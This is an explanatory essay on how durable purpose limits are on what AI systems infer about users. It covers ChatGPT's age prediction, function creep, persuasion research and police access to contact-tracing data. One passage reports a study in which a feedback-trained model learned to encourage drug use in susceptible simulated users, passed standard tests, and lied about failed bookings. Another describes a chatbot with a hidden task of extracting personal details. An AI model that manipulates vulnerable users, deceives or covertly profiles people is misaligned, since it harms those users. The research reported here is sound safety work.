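# How durable are purpose limits on what AI systems may infer about their users

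## What a purpose limit is, and where AI systems need one

A purpose limit is a rule that data about a person, or a conclusion drawn from that data, may be used only for the purposes stated for it. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) traces the idea to the beginnings of data protection law. With AI systems, the problem extends beyond recorded data to guesses about the user. A chatbot can estimate a user's age or mood even if the user never mentions either. Its makers often want the estimate so they can protect the user, but advertisers, insurers and police may want it for other purposes.

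ChatGPT is a current example. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that a model would estimate which accounts probably belong to people under 18. The model weighs how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT reduces the account's exposure to gore, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and some other material. When OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to the safer version. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account can be moved into the teen version even if its owner has already given a date of birth.

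OpenAI also has other uses for the age estimate. It began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, and its *Ads in ChatGPT* lists age prediction as one of the grounds for keeping them out of under-18 accounts. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table comparing adult and teen accounts, applies the same split to search filtering, parents' ability to turn off a health-data feature, and a ban on adults starting private conversations with teenagers in the video app Sora. Before the age-prediction model launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, failing that, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

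OpenAI presents all of these uses as protective, and none is evidence of abuse. But a mark that keeps advertisements away from minors also identifies the accounts that may be shown them. Whether a further use would break the limit depends heavily on how the company words the purpose. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* says that the company may estimate a user's age "to give you an age-appropriate experience". Keeping advertisements off an account fits that description, and so would many other uses. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies tend to define purposes broadly, and gives "improving services" as an example.

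### Inferences that protect and expose

An inference is a conclusion about a person that the person did not state. A protective inference is one made to shield that person or others from harm. The system may then attach a flag, a mark on the user or the conversation that can stay on the account for years or disappear when the chat ends.

Inferences about a person's vulnerability and persuadability need particular care. Vulnerability is a lasting or passing condition that makes a person easier to harm or exploit, such as youth, addiction or acute distress. Persuadability is how far a given message or approach is likely to change a particular person's belief or action. A person can be persuadable without being vulnerable, like a shopper undecided between two kettles, and someone in deep distress may resist every argument. Both kinds of inference are prone to repurposing, the use of data, an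 inference or a model for something other than its stated purpose, because a system needs much the same information to protect someone from pressure as to apply it effectively.

### Collecting, inferring, storing, using

A rule can restrict the gathering of data, the drawing of an inference from it, the storing of the result, or the use of the result. ChatGPT's age check happens to contain all four. An adult whom the model has taken for a teenager can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI does not receive the selfie or the document, which limits what it collects. After verification it stops running age prediction on that account, which limits inference. Persona deletes the image within seven days, which limits storage. And OpenAI undertakes to use the date of birth or age estimate it gets back only as its privacy policy describes,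 which limits use. (The user buys freedom from the inference by showing a face or a passport to a third party, so one limit comes at the cost of new collection elsewhere.)

People writing one of these limits can easily believe they have written another. Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to test privacy controls for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In one, a user runs eight ordinary searches, including ones about the side effects of metformin (a diabetes drug), food benefits and signs of anxiety. A classifier turns the searches into a profile covering health, money, housing, mental health and job status. If the user has opted out of inference, a check inside the search tool blocks each entry before it reaches the profile. This control is labelled as a limit on inference but only limits storage, because the classifier still runs and the inferences are,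 in the paper's words, "still computed but not kept".

The difference matters whenever someone can act on a result immediately. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) imagine an insurer whose scoring system estimates an applicant's psychiatric condition partway through its calculation. The system never stores or displays the estimate, but the score still reflects it.

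Storage limits can also be looser than their names suggest. Kochar and colleagues audited the documented controls of 30 AI products in October 2026 and found "temporary" or "incognito" modes that kept conversations for 24 hours at Perplexity, 72 hours at Google's Gemini and 30 days at Anthropic's Claude.

The safest limits prevent an inference from being made at all, because nobody can misuse an estimate that doesn't exist. Such limits are mostly unavailable for inferences meant to protect users, since a system that may not estimate age cannot treat unverified teenagers differently. Protecting them requires allowing the estimate and then limiting how it is stored and used. The limits on use must be followed for as long as the system keeps the age flag.

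### Function creep, or innovation

The failure of a purpose limit is usually called function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year use the term but that none had analysed it, and defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system. The change is transformative because it alters what the system is for, and imperceptible because people do not notice it while it is happening. This makes it contestable, since a change of this size called for a debate that did not take place.

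Koops mainly argues that the term exposes a change in kind that looks like a change in degree. The age estimate first hides gore, then filters searches, then governs advertisements, and each step adds a setting that reads the same field. The company could next let advertisers bid for accounts that the model puts just above 18, though nothing suggests that OpenAI plans this. An engineer would see that as one more setting, but for the user it would be a different system, because the estimate would now be used for the advertisers' benefit. Real cases can be as gradual. An entry in a digital-ethics glossary, *function creep*, cites research on forensic DNA databases in Britain and Norway, whose purposes were expanded in the name of security until some citizens were confronted with family ties they had not known about.

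Function creep is repurposing that happens gradually and without an open decision. Other repurposing can be sudden, open and lawful. Altman's statement about contacting parents and the authorities came four months before the age model launched, so that policy is not an example of function creep, even if it is a bad one.

Many people would describe the same kind of change as innovation, and they have a case, because the tools are general. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, reproduces a passage from the book *Infoglut* in which Mark Andrejevic quotes an analyst who says that the techniques used to spot bad credit risks, or customers about to change phone company, can equally be used to fight terrorism. Andrejevic concludes that function creep becomes "all but irresistible". Researchers also value unexpected findings, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier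 report that most contributions to the debate on big data have judged purpose limits incompatible with that kind of discovery. Some of these discoveries protect people. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, points to a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used a hospital risk-scoring system for a purpose its designers had not intended. They found that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients because it used spending on care as a stand-in for need. A strict enough purpose limit might have prevented this study.

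In an earlier version of the same paper, Koops separates creep from innovation by asking whether anyone has properly acknowledged the change as a transformation that needs discussion. This test is workable for someone drafting a rule, because it can be written as a duty to announce and defend each new purpose. But a company can be open about a new purpose that is still harmful.

Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed, and that calling this "creep" wrongly implies that it is an exception and that someone has it under control. Kornweitz's best example is the World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients and announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would take them for suppliers of data to the United States, although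 the Programme said that Palantir had no access to the database of recipients. Koops's definition does not cover this case, because the system's activity had not changed. A drafter can still use both accounts. Koops provides a test for a change that has already happened, while Kornweitz gives a reason to assume from the start that somebody will want a second use, and that people may be endangered by what others merely suspect.

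### Four routes out of the original purpose

Data given or inferred for one purpose reaches another by four routes:

1. The same holder finds a new use. An employer installs a system to control who enters the premises and later tracks attendance with it, to take an example from Kornweitz.
2. The data passes to another body. UK Biobank, a British store of volunteers' health data, shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recount.
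3. The state compels disclosure. Police obtain a court order for conversations that a company had kept in order to detect abuse.
4. Someone reuses a model trained on the data. A hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from patients' voices, and an insurer runs it on people who telephone for a policy.

Transferring data to other organizations can make it less reliable as well as divert it from its original purpose. *Criminal Data Function Creep* examines how American companies turn court records, created to process cases, into background reports and risk scores that they sell. It draws on interviews and on the public and private records of 104 New Jersey residents, who faced entries that were incorrect, misleading or impossible for them to know about.

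Unlike the other routes, compulsion can work even when the holder is entirely unwilling. An override is a legal power that defeats a purpose limit, such as a police order or a court order. The use of overrides can also expand beyond its original scope. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a national system of AI-agent identities in China, concedes that an authority with power to trace agents in cases of serious crime may come to trace them over administrative infractions and civil disputes. Requiring legal process helps only while the range of accepted legal instruments stays narrow, and the paper says no protocol can remove the risk of such expansion.

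The hospital model is hypothetical, but it shows a gap in the older rules. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suppose that the researchers have anonymised everything properly. The trained model then counts as anonymous data, so European data protection law does not prevent its sale. The law does apply when the insurer runs the model on a particular applicant, but an applicant who refuses consent is likely to go without insurance. The people harmed may never have been patients at the hospital. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose attaching the limit to the model itself, so that nobody may train, use or transfer it except for the purposes for which the training data was collected. As with the hospital model, a company could transfer an age-prediction model without releasing any user's records.

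### Who makes the commitment, and who can undo it

Purpose limits come in six main forms, which differ in who can loosen them.

| Commitment | Who makes it | Who can loosen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company promise | The company, in a policy, help page or public statement | The company |
| Internal oversight body | A board or committee inside the organisation that holds the data | The organisation, by changing the body's remit or ignoring its advice |
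| Agency policy | A public authority, in its own rules | The authority, or the government above it |
| Statute | A legislature, for a particular system or kind of data | The legislature |
| General data protection law | A legislature, for personal data of nearly every kind | The legislature, and courts or regulators through interpretation |
| Technical design | Engineers, in code or hardware | Whoever controls the next version |

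A purpose limit's survival is weak evidence that it is durable, since many limits last only because no one wants to break them. A limit has held if someone wanted the forbidden use, someone independent could check for it, and no such use was found.

OpenAI's promise about age data depends on its privacy policy, which the company can rewrite. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) was updated on 10 September. The company's table of teen protections more openly leaves room for change, since it says teenagers are "not currently" shown advertisements. Internal bodies can stop a use before the public hears of it, but only if they think to ask about it, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier find that research ethics committees often fail to recognise the reuse of trained models as a hazard.

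A statute can go further and set out a closed list, which names every permitted use and forbids the rest. India's data protection act does this for uses that need no consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company that wants to train a model on existing customer data, where the original consent did not cover training, must ask for consent again, anonymise the data or leave it alone. The same list also permits functions performed under law in the interest of national security, and compliance with court orders, so these overrides are part of the limit itself.

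The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a general standard instead of a list of uses. Anyone who collects personal data must specify the purpose and may not process the data further in a way incompatible with it. People can disagree about how close a new use must be to the original purpose to pass this compatibility test.

Technical safeguards are meant to make the forbidden use impossible, or at least conspicuous, as the check inside the search tool does. Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou have proposed that predictive police systems should pause whenever it is unclear whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, and wait for a human to clear it. Kornweitz objects that a pause also harms people, such as those waiting for the system to issue their documents. Kochar and colleagues note that privacy controls are also subject to exceptions for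 legal obligations, under which OpenAI, for instance, may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days.

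## What is being limited: inferring vulnerability and persuadability

Anyone drafting a limit on an inference has to know where in the system the inference exists. A self-harm flag may be a field in a database, which an engineer can find and delete, but an estimate that the user is poor may exist only as a pattern of numbers inside the model, perhaps without anyone at the company having asked for it.

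### What ordinary text gives away

Language models could already guess personal traits from unremarkable text in 2023. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, took 520 public Reddit profiles, labelled them by hand for eight attributes such as age, income and relationship status, and had nine models guess the same attributes from the comments. The best model's first guess matched the label about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. Given a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne. (The labels were the researchers' own readings of the profiles, so the 85% measures agreement with careful readers, who may themselves have been wrong.)

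Anonymisation tools did not prevent this, because they left in the slang and context that the models relied on. The study also simulated a chatbot with a hidden second task of steering a friendly conversation towards answers that revealed personal details. A rule against asking users their age would not stop such a system from finding it out.

Later studies gave the models less information. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, supplied only an X username. Models with web access looked up the account and inferred age, gender, class and politics with what the researchers call moderate to high accuracy. For accounts with little activity, the models relied on names and profile pictures, which skewed their guesses about gender and politics.

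A model can infer personal traits without seeing anything the person has written. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used 435,314 advertisements that Facebook showed to 891 Australian volunteers, recorded by a browser plug-in. Given a person's full ad history, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right 75% of the time, and its age estimates were off by less than one bracket on average. It identified the preferred political party in 40% of cases, compared with 20% for random guesses weighted by population figures. For the exact income bracket, it did no better than always guessing the most common one. The paper describes "alarming accuracy", which overstates the results for anything except gender and age.

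Even so, the study exposes a gap in an existing limit. In 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by political beliefs, health causes or religious practices. Its delivery system still showed different advertisements to different people, and the study found that socioeconomically vulnerable users received more gambling advertisements. A coupon-finding browser extension with permission to read the page could collect the advertisements a user sees and infer some of the traits that Meta no longer lets advertisers target. Meta's rule would not cover the extension's maker, because it binds advertisers who use Meta's tools.

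### Where the inference sits

The easiest form of inference to regulate is the dedicated classifier, a separate model built to make one kind of prediction. Developers train it on conversations that people have labelled, for example by whether they show a risk of self-harm, so that it can give a new conversation a score between 0 and 1. They then choose a threshold above which the system attaches a flag. OpenAI's age prediction is also a dedicated model. Someone drafting a purpose limit can name the score, the threshold and the flag, and specify who may see each.

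A memory or profile is less narrowly defined. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system first extracts facts from a user's messages, then draws conclusions from them. Someone who asks for help with a sick-leave email to her manager has stated very little, but a model could guess her position at work, how she gets on with the manager and something about her health.

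Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, show how such material reaches the chatbot. In their experiment at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. For one group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers to a long questionnaire into plain phrases, so that a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task". For another group, the system rewrote a running summary of the conversations at the end of each day. In both cases, the text went into the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the conversation starts. Users and auditors can read such a profile, which is an advantage. But free text has no fixed list of contents, and a ban on "distress flags" would not obviously cover a sentence noting that the user has seemed low since her divorce.

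A model with no memory still forms an estimate of the user during the conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes how Chen, Wu and colleagues read such estimates out of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations by imaginary users with a specified age, gender, education and social class. They fed each conversation to LLaMa2Chat, added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 numbers that a layer held at the last word.

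They trained a probe on these numbers, a simple classifier that computes p = σ(x · θ). Here x is the list of numbers, θ is a list of one weight per number, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations held back from training. With 19 real users, accuracy for age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns.

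A probe might find information that the model holds but never uses. To test this, the researchers shifted the model's internal numbers towards one attribute, and its answers changed. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low. The model's estimate of the user can therefore affect its answers even if nobody reads that estimate. LLaMa2Chat is an old model, and none of the four attributes is distress or persuadability, but the method needs only labelled conversations and access to the model's internals. A strict ban on inferring a user's class would probably rule out the chatbot itself, so a drafter could more realistically forbid training a probe for class or saving its readings.

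Models can also learn to treat vulnerable users differently when training rewards it, even if nobody asks them to score vulnerability and no record marks a user as vulnerable. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy setting, 2% of these users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use, and their background notes hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the others. This happened even when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

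Standard tests for flattery and toxicity missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same on them as the original. In a separate booking task, the researchers tried to fix the problem by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking. Because every user was simulated, the experiment shows what such training can produce but not how often deployed chatbots behave this way. To detect this behavior, an auditor would have to compare the answers given to matched users who differ only in signs of vulnerability.

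In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came even closer to estimating persuadability. They used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict, at each turn, how far a candidate reply would shift the user's belief. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points for open models and about 0.63 for commercial ones. Each prediction can be discarded once the reply is sent, so a ban on keeping persuadability profiles would not prevent the technique.

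### When three flags in four are wrong

Vulnerability flags have a further problem, an arithmetic one, that would affect even a good classifier. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 2% of whom are in crisis. The classifier flags 80% of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
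| In crisis | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Not in crisis | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 65,000 flags are right, about one in four. People who are not in crisis outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than the classifier's successes do. With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of users in crisis, the share of flags that are right is

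s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

If only 0.2% of users were in crisis, the share would fall to about 3%.

Whether one correct flag in four is good enough depends on what the company does with the flags. With about three wrong flags for each right one, acting on every flag does more good than harm only if the benefit to a person in crisis is more than about three times the harm to a person who is not. Offering a helpline number easily meets that condition, because the 49,000 people flagged wrongly can ignore the message, and some of the 16,000 flagged correctly may badly need the number.

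Calling the police, by contrast, would send officers to 49,000 people who are not in crisis. Some would be frightened, and some have good reason to avoid the police. It also would not help all of the remaining 16,000, because not everyone in crisis is in immediate danger.

Better classifiers would help, but getting nine flags in ten right without missing more people would take a specificity of about 99.8%. A second check is more practical. If a reviewer had the same error rates as the classifier and made independent mistakes, 15,250 flags would remain and 84% of them would be right, but the system would miss 7,200 people in crisis instead of 4,000. Independence is an optimistic assumption when the reviewer and the classifier work from the same conversation.

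A threshold therefore suits some purposes and not others. A company that uses flags only to offer helplines should set a low threshold and tolerate false alarms, much as OpenAI gives users the teen version when it is unsure of their age. If the flags later reach an insurer or the police, the recipient may not know that most of them are wrong. Anyone who permits a second use of the flags should require a new assessment of their errors for that use.

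### How much knowing the person adds to persuasion

Early experiments on tailored persuasion gave conflicting results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, in which messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reported no such advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to personal attributes, although tailored and generic messages were both persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended their result but agreed that it might be a lower bound, since they had tried one model and one way of prompting it.

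The disagreement may come partly from what each team measured. Akbulut and colleagues report that the outcomes in the studies by Matz and colleagues included how persuasive people judged a message to be and how much they would pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and actual attitude change as separate outcomes because earlier experiments had found that the two can differ.

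Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, put 900 people into short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than those who debated a human without them. This figure is easy to misread as the effect of personalisation alone, because the comparison changes both the debater and the information. Human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same facts.

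Isolating the value of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant advantage there too, but *Author Correction*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, disclosed a calculation error in September 2026. The estimated gain in odds is 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6% (P = 0.07). Salvi and colleagues now write that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalisation.

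Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations by giving the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, by training models on conversations that included personal details, or by using a personalised version of the system that picks the most persuasive reply. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method added more than 1 point. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.34 points, and telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29.

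The two experiments are compatible, because the smaller one's confidence interval is wide enough to include a slight gain. The larger one is a better guide to the size of the effect, though its newest models date from the first half of 2025.

Newer work mostly points the same way, though there is less of it than public concern would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations, and personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In both, messages personalised for the wrong type of recipient raised less than generic ones, so a seller who acts on a mistaken inference can do worse than one who doesn't personalise.

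*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* reports a live test on Meta's platforms in which three models adapted advertisements to four demographic groups without significantly improving engagement. In a five-day experiment, Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how close users felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

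### What a persuadability score is worth

On this evidence, anyone who wants help choosing words seems to have little reason to pay for a persuadability score, because generic persuasion already works well. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to push those titles. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the chatbot's figure to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant fall. The experiment varied the instructions and the labelling, but did not test whether knowing more about the shopper would increase the effect.

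The argument for the score's value rests largely on uses that these experiments did not test. The experiments tailored messages to people the researchers had already recruited. A score can also select whom to approach and when, which matters if each approach uses up a discount, a salesperson's time or a scarce advertising slot. In addition, a method that adds 0.43 points on average might have no effect on most people and a large effect on a few. The model that Williams and colleagues trained, for example, harmed just 2% of users.

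A gain of 0.43 points on top of 8.34 is about 5% more persuasion, which looks small in a political experiment but may be attractive to a shop. The figure is only a rough guide to sales because the experiment measured opinions, not purchases. Still, a company that already estimates age or distress to protect users could try for such a gain at little extra cost.

A company therefore gives up little today by promising not to score persuadability, though that could change quickly if someone finds a profitable use for the scores. Limits on estimating vulnerability are under more pressure, because companies have protective reasons to make those estimates anyway. Most of the persuasion in these experiments did not depend on a profile, so limiting it would take rules about what a chatbot may try to do to its users.

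### What users accept

People seem to object less to an inference about them than to where it goes. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history, and 18 regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. Average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.17 for intrusive inferences that didn't surprise them. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows."

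Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI platform would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act on the user's behalf. Some participants feared that advertisers would exploit health conditions or other vulnerabilities. Participants judged 166 inferences accurate but thought 23 of those were of no use for the system to know. They resisted inferences about relationships the most and those about interests the least.

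The earlier dashboard study by Chen, Wu and colleagues fits this pattern. Its 19 participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's estimates of them, and three worried that the same estimates would be used for targeted advertising.

These are small groups of people who already use chatbots comfortably. The inferences that Monteiro and colleagues showed participants came from a research tool and may not match what ChatGPT itself infers. Their questions also tied each recipient to one use, so the ratings don't show whether participants disliked advertisers or advertising itself. The difference matters for a platform that sells advertisements itself, as OpenAI now does. A user who is happy for ChatGPT to notice her anxiety and answer more gently has not said whether OpenAI may use that inference to choose an advertisement.

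## How to tell whether a limit held: the contact-tracing record

ChatGPT's age estimate dates only from January 2026, so it is too early to know whether the limits on it will last. Covid-19 contact tracing has a longer record. Between 2020 and 2022, several governments gathered data on where people had been or whom they had been near, said they would use it only to trace infections, and protected it in quite different ways. Police in several of those places also wanted the data.

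### What counts as holding

A limit has held if people wanted the forbidden use and an independent check found no violations. The best evidence that people wanted it is a record of attempts, such as police orders, refused requests or a politician asking for an exception.

An outside watchdog can check whether a limit held only if it can demand the organisation's records and those records exist, which usually means a log of who opened what. It also has to search the places where misuse would happen. A regulator learns little about secret access from a lack of complaints, because people can't complain about access they don't know about.

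Limits that fail this test do so in different ways:

- A limit is broken when someone uses the data for a purpose that the collector had ruled out when people handed it over.
- A limit is narrowed when a legislature openly permits some of the uses that the limit used to forbid.
- A limit is repaired when a breach leads to a new rule that closes the route the data took.
- A limit is untested when there is no sign that anybody tried for the forbidden use, or when nobody independent could have found out.

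A lawful use can count as a breach here, because someone who handed over data relying on a promise loses the same protection whether or not the police had a valid order. A single system can go through several of these stages, so a verdict has to be about a specific rule during a specific period.

### Why the known cases mislead

Published cases overrepresent breaches, because reporters have no story when a police force leaves a database alone, and few researchers write up a rule that everyone followed. Suppose governments set 100 limits and broke 10. If half the breaches came to light, and somebody documented one in 20 of the limits that held, the published record would contain five breaches and four or five successes. A reader would conclude that about half of limits fail, when only one in ten did.

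Secrecy has the opposite effect, because an undiscovered breach looks like compliance. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so we can't calculate a failure rate by counting published cases.

German politicians ran into this problem in early 2022, after police obtained data from Luca, a check-in app. In *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern*, Rogat (2022), a member of Berlin's parliament, asked how often the city's police, prosecutors and domestic intelligence service had sought such data. The interior department replied that it kept no statistics. Bavaria's government told the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, that searching individual files would take too much time and staff, though its police units knew of no cases involving Luca. Oehlrich (2022) asked a similar question in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in *Luca-App*, and that government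 knew of no similar cases either. These answers are weak evidence of compliance, because a case can be recorded in a file without anyone at headquarters knowing about it.

Comparing systems that had the same purpose in the same years helps a little, because it includes some where nothing went wrong. But somebody still thought each of the five below was worth investigating. South Australia and New South Wales also restricted check-in data to contact tracing, according to iTnews' *WA moves to plug legislative gaps after cops access check-in app data*. Showing that those limits held would take an audit like the one that uncovered police access in Western Australia.

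### Singapore: a promise, then a list of exceptions

Singapore's TraceTogether, an app and a wearable token, used Bluetooth to log which other users had been nearby. OpenGov Asia reported that the government described contact tracing as the programme's sole purpose. By February 2021 more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token.

On 5 January 2021, Singapore's Parliament heard that police had already used TraceTogether data once in a murder case, according to The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder* (2021). This was lawful because the Criminal Procedure Code, which predated the app, let police demand data from anyone, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. Ministers' promise to limit the data's use was therefore wrong when they made it. On 8 January, the government acknowledged "our error in not stating" that the code applied,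 in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021).

The government then chose to legislate for some police use. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from the digital ministry, sets out seven categories of serious offence for which investigators could use the data:

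- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape.

The new law overrode every other statute, which closed the original gap. Smart Nation's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* explained that a public officer who misused the data risked a fine of $20,000 and two years in prison, and that any change to the rules needed Parliament's approval. Tan (2021), the minister of state for home affairs, added in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that only officers of inspector rank or above could make a request, that the Criminal Investigation Department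 had to approve it, and that the police would log who opened the data. The new limit was weaker than the one users had heard about when they signed up, but stronger than the one the law had given them until then.

Several members of Parliament asked the government to add outrage of modesty (roughly, molestation) and offences against vulnerable people to the seven categories. Tan agreed that the data would help the police solve these crimes but refused to extend the list.

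Tan told Parliament that the police had requested TraceTogether data once, for a murder in May 2020, and had obtained nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. In April 2022 the home affairs minister gave the same count and said that no investigation had used the data since (Shanmugam, 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*).

Both men were ministers answering for their own police force, so their statements are not an independent check. They may well be accurate, since a false statement to Parliament would have been risky. The government's February 2024 announcement that the data had been deleted is not an independent check either. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued for an audit. On the evidence available, the promise was broken and then narrowed by law, and the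 narrower limit remains untested.

The deletion also had an exception for the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder case, which the police are keeping indefinitely. In January 2021, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of TraceTogether, had told Parliament that police data of no particular use would be deleted. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the police might have to disclose the data if someone challenges the conviction or sentence many years later. That is a reasonable concern for a fair trial, but it means that long after the pandemic, the police still hold data from a single request that gained investigators nothing.

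### Western Australia: a promise, then a repair

Users of Western Australia's SafeWA app scanned a code at the entrance to a venue. The app recorded their name, phone number and email address with the place and time, and the health department kept the record for 28 days. When the app launched on 25 November 2020, the state premier, Mark McGowan, wrote on Facebook that only authorised health department contact tracers would be able to see the data, The Conversation reported.

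*When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) describes what happened next. On 5 December, a direction signed by the police commissioner, Christopher Dawson, made check-in compulsory at certain venues, with a penalty of up to 12 months in prison or a fine of $50,000. A week later, a gunman murdered a former biker-gang leader at a Perth motorsport venue. By 14 December the police had an order for the SafeWA data, and on 23 December they received the details of 1,639 check-ins.

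By late May 2021 the police had tried seven times to obtain SafeWA data, six times with an order and once with a request. They succeeded three times and received data on more than 2,400 people. The investigations included the murder and a stabbing, but also a possible breach of quarantine and an assault that left someone with a cut lip. Dawson defended the police by pointing to the shooting and the stabbing. "This is not just police fishing around," he said, as quoted in iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

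Here too the police acted lawfully. The orders compelled the health department to produce a business record, and refusing without a reasonable excuse would have been an offence. The app's own privacy policy had also allowed disclosures that the law required. McGowan's promise was therefore stricter than the document users had to accept, and anyone who compared the two could have spotted the gap. (Morris and Bunn doubt that check-ins were really business records, but the state's solicitor had advised that they were.)

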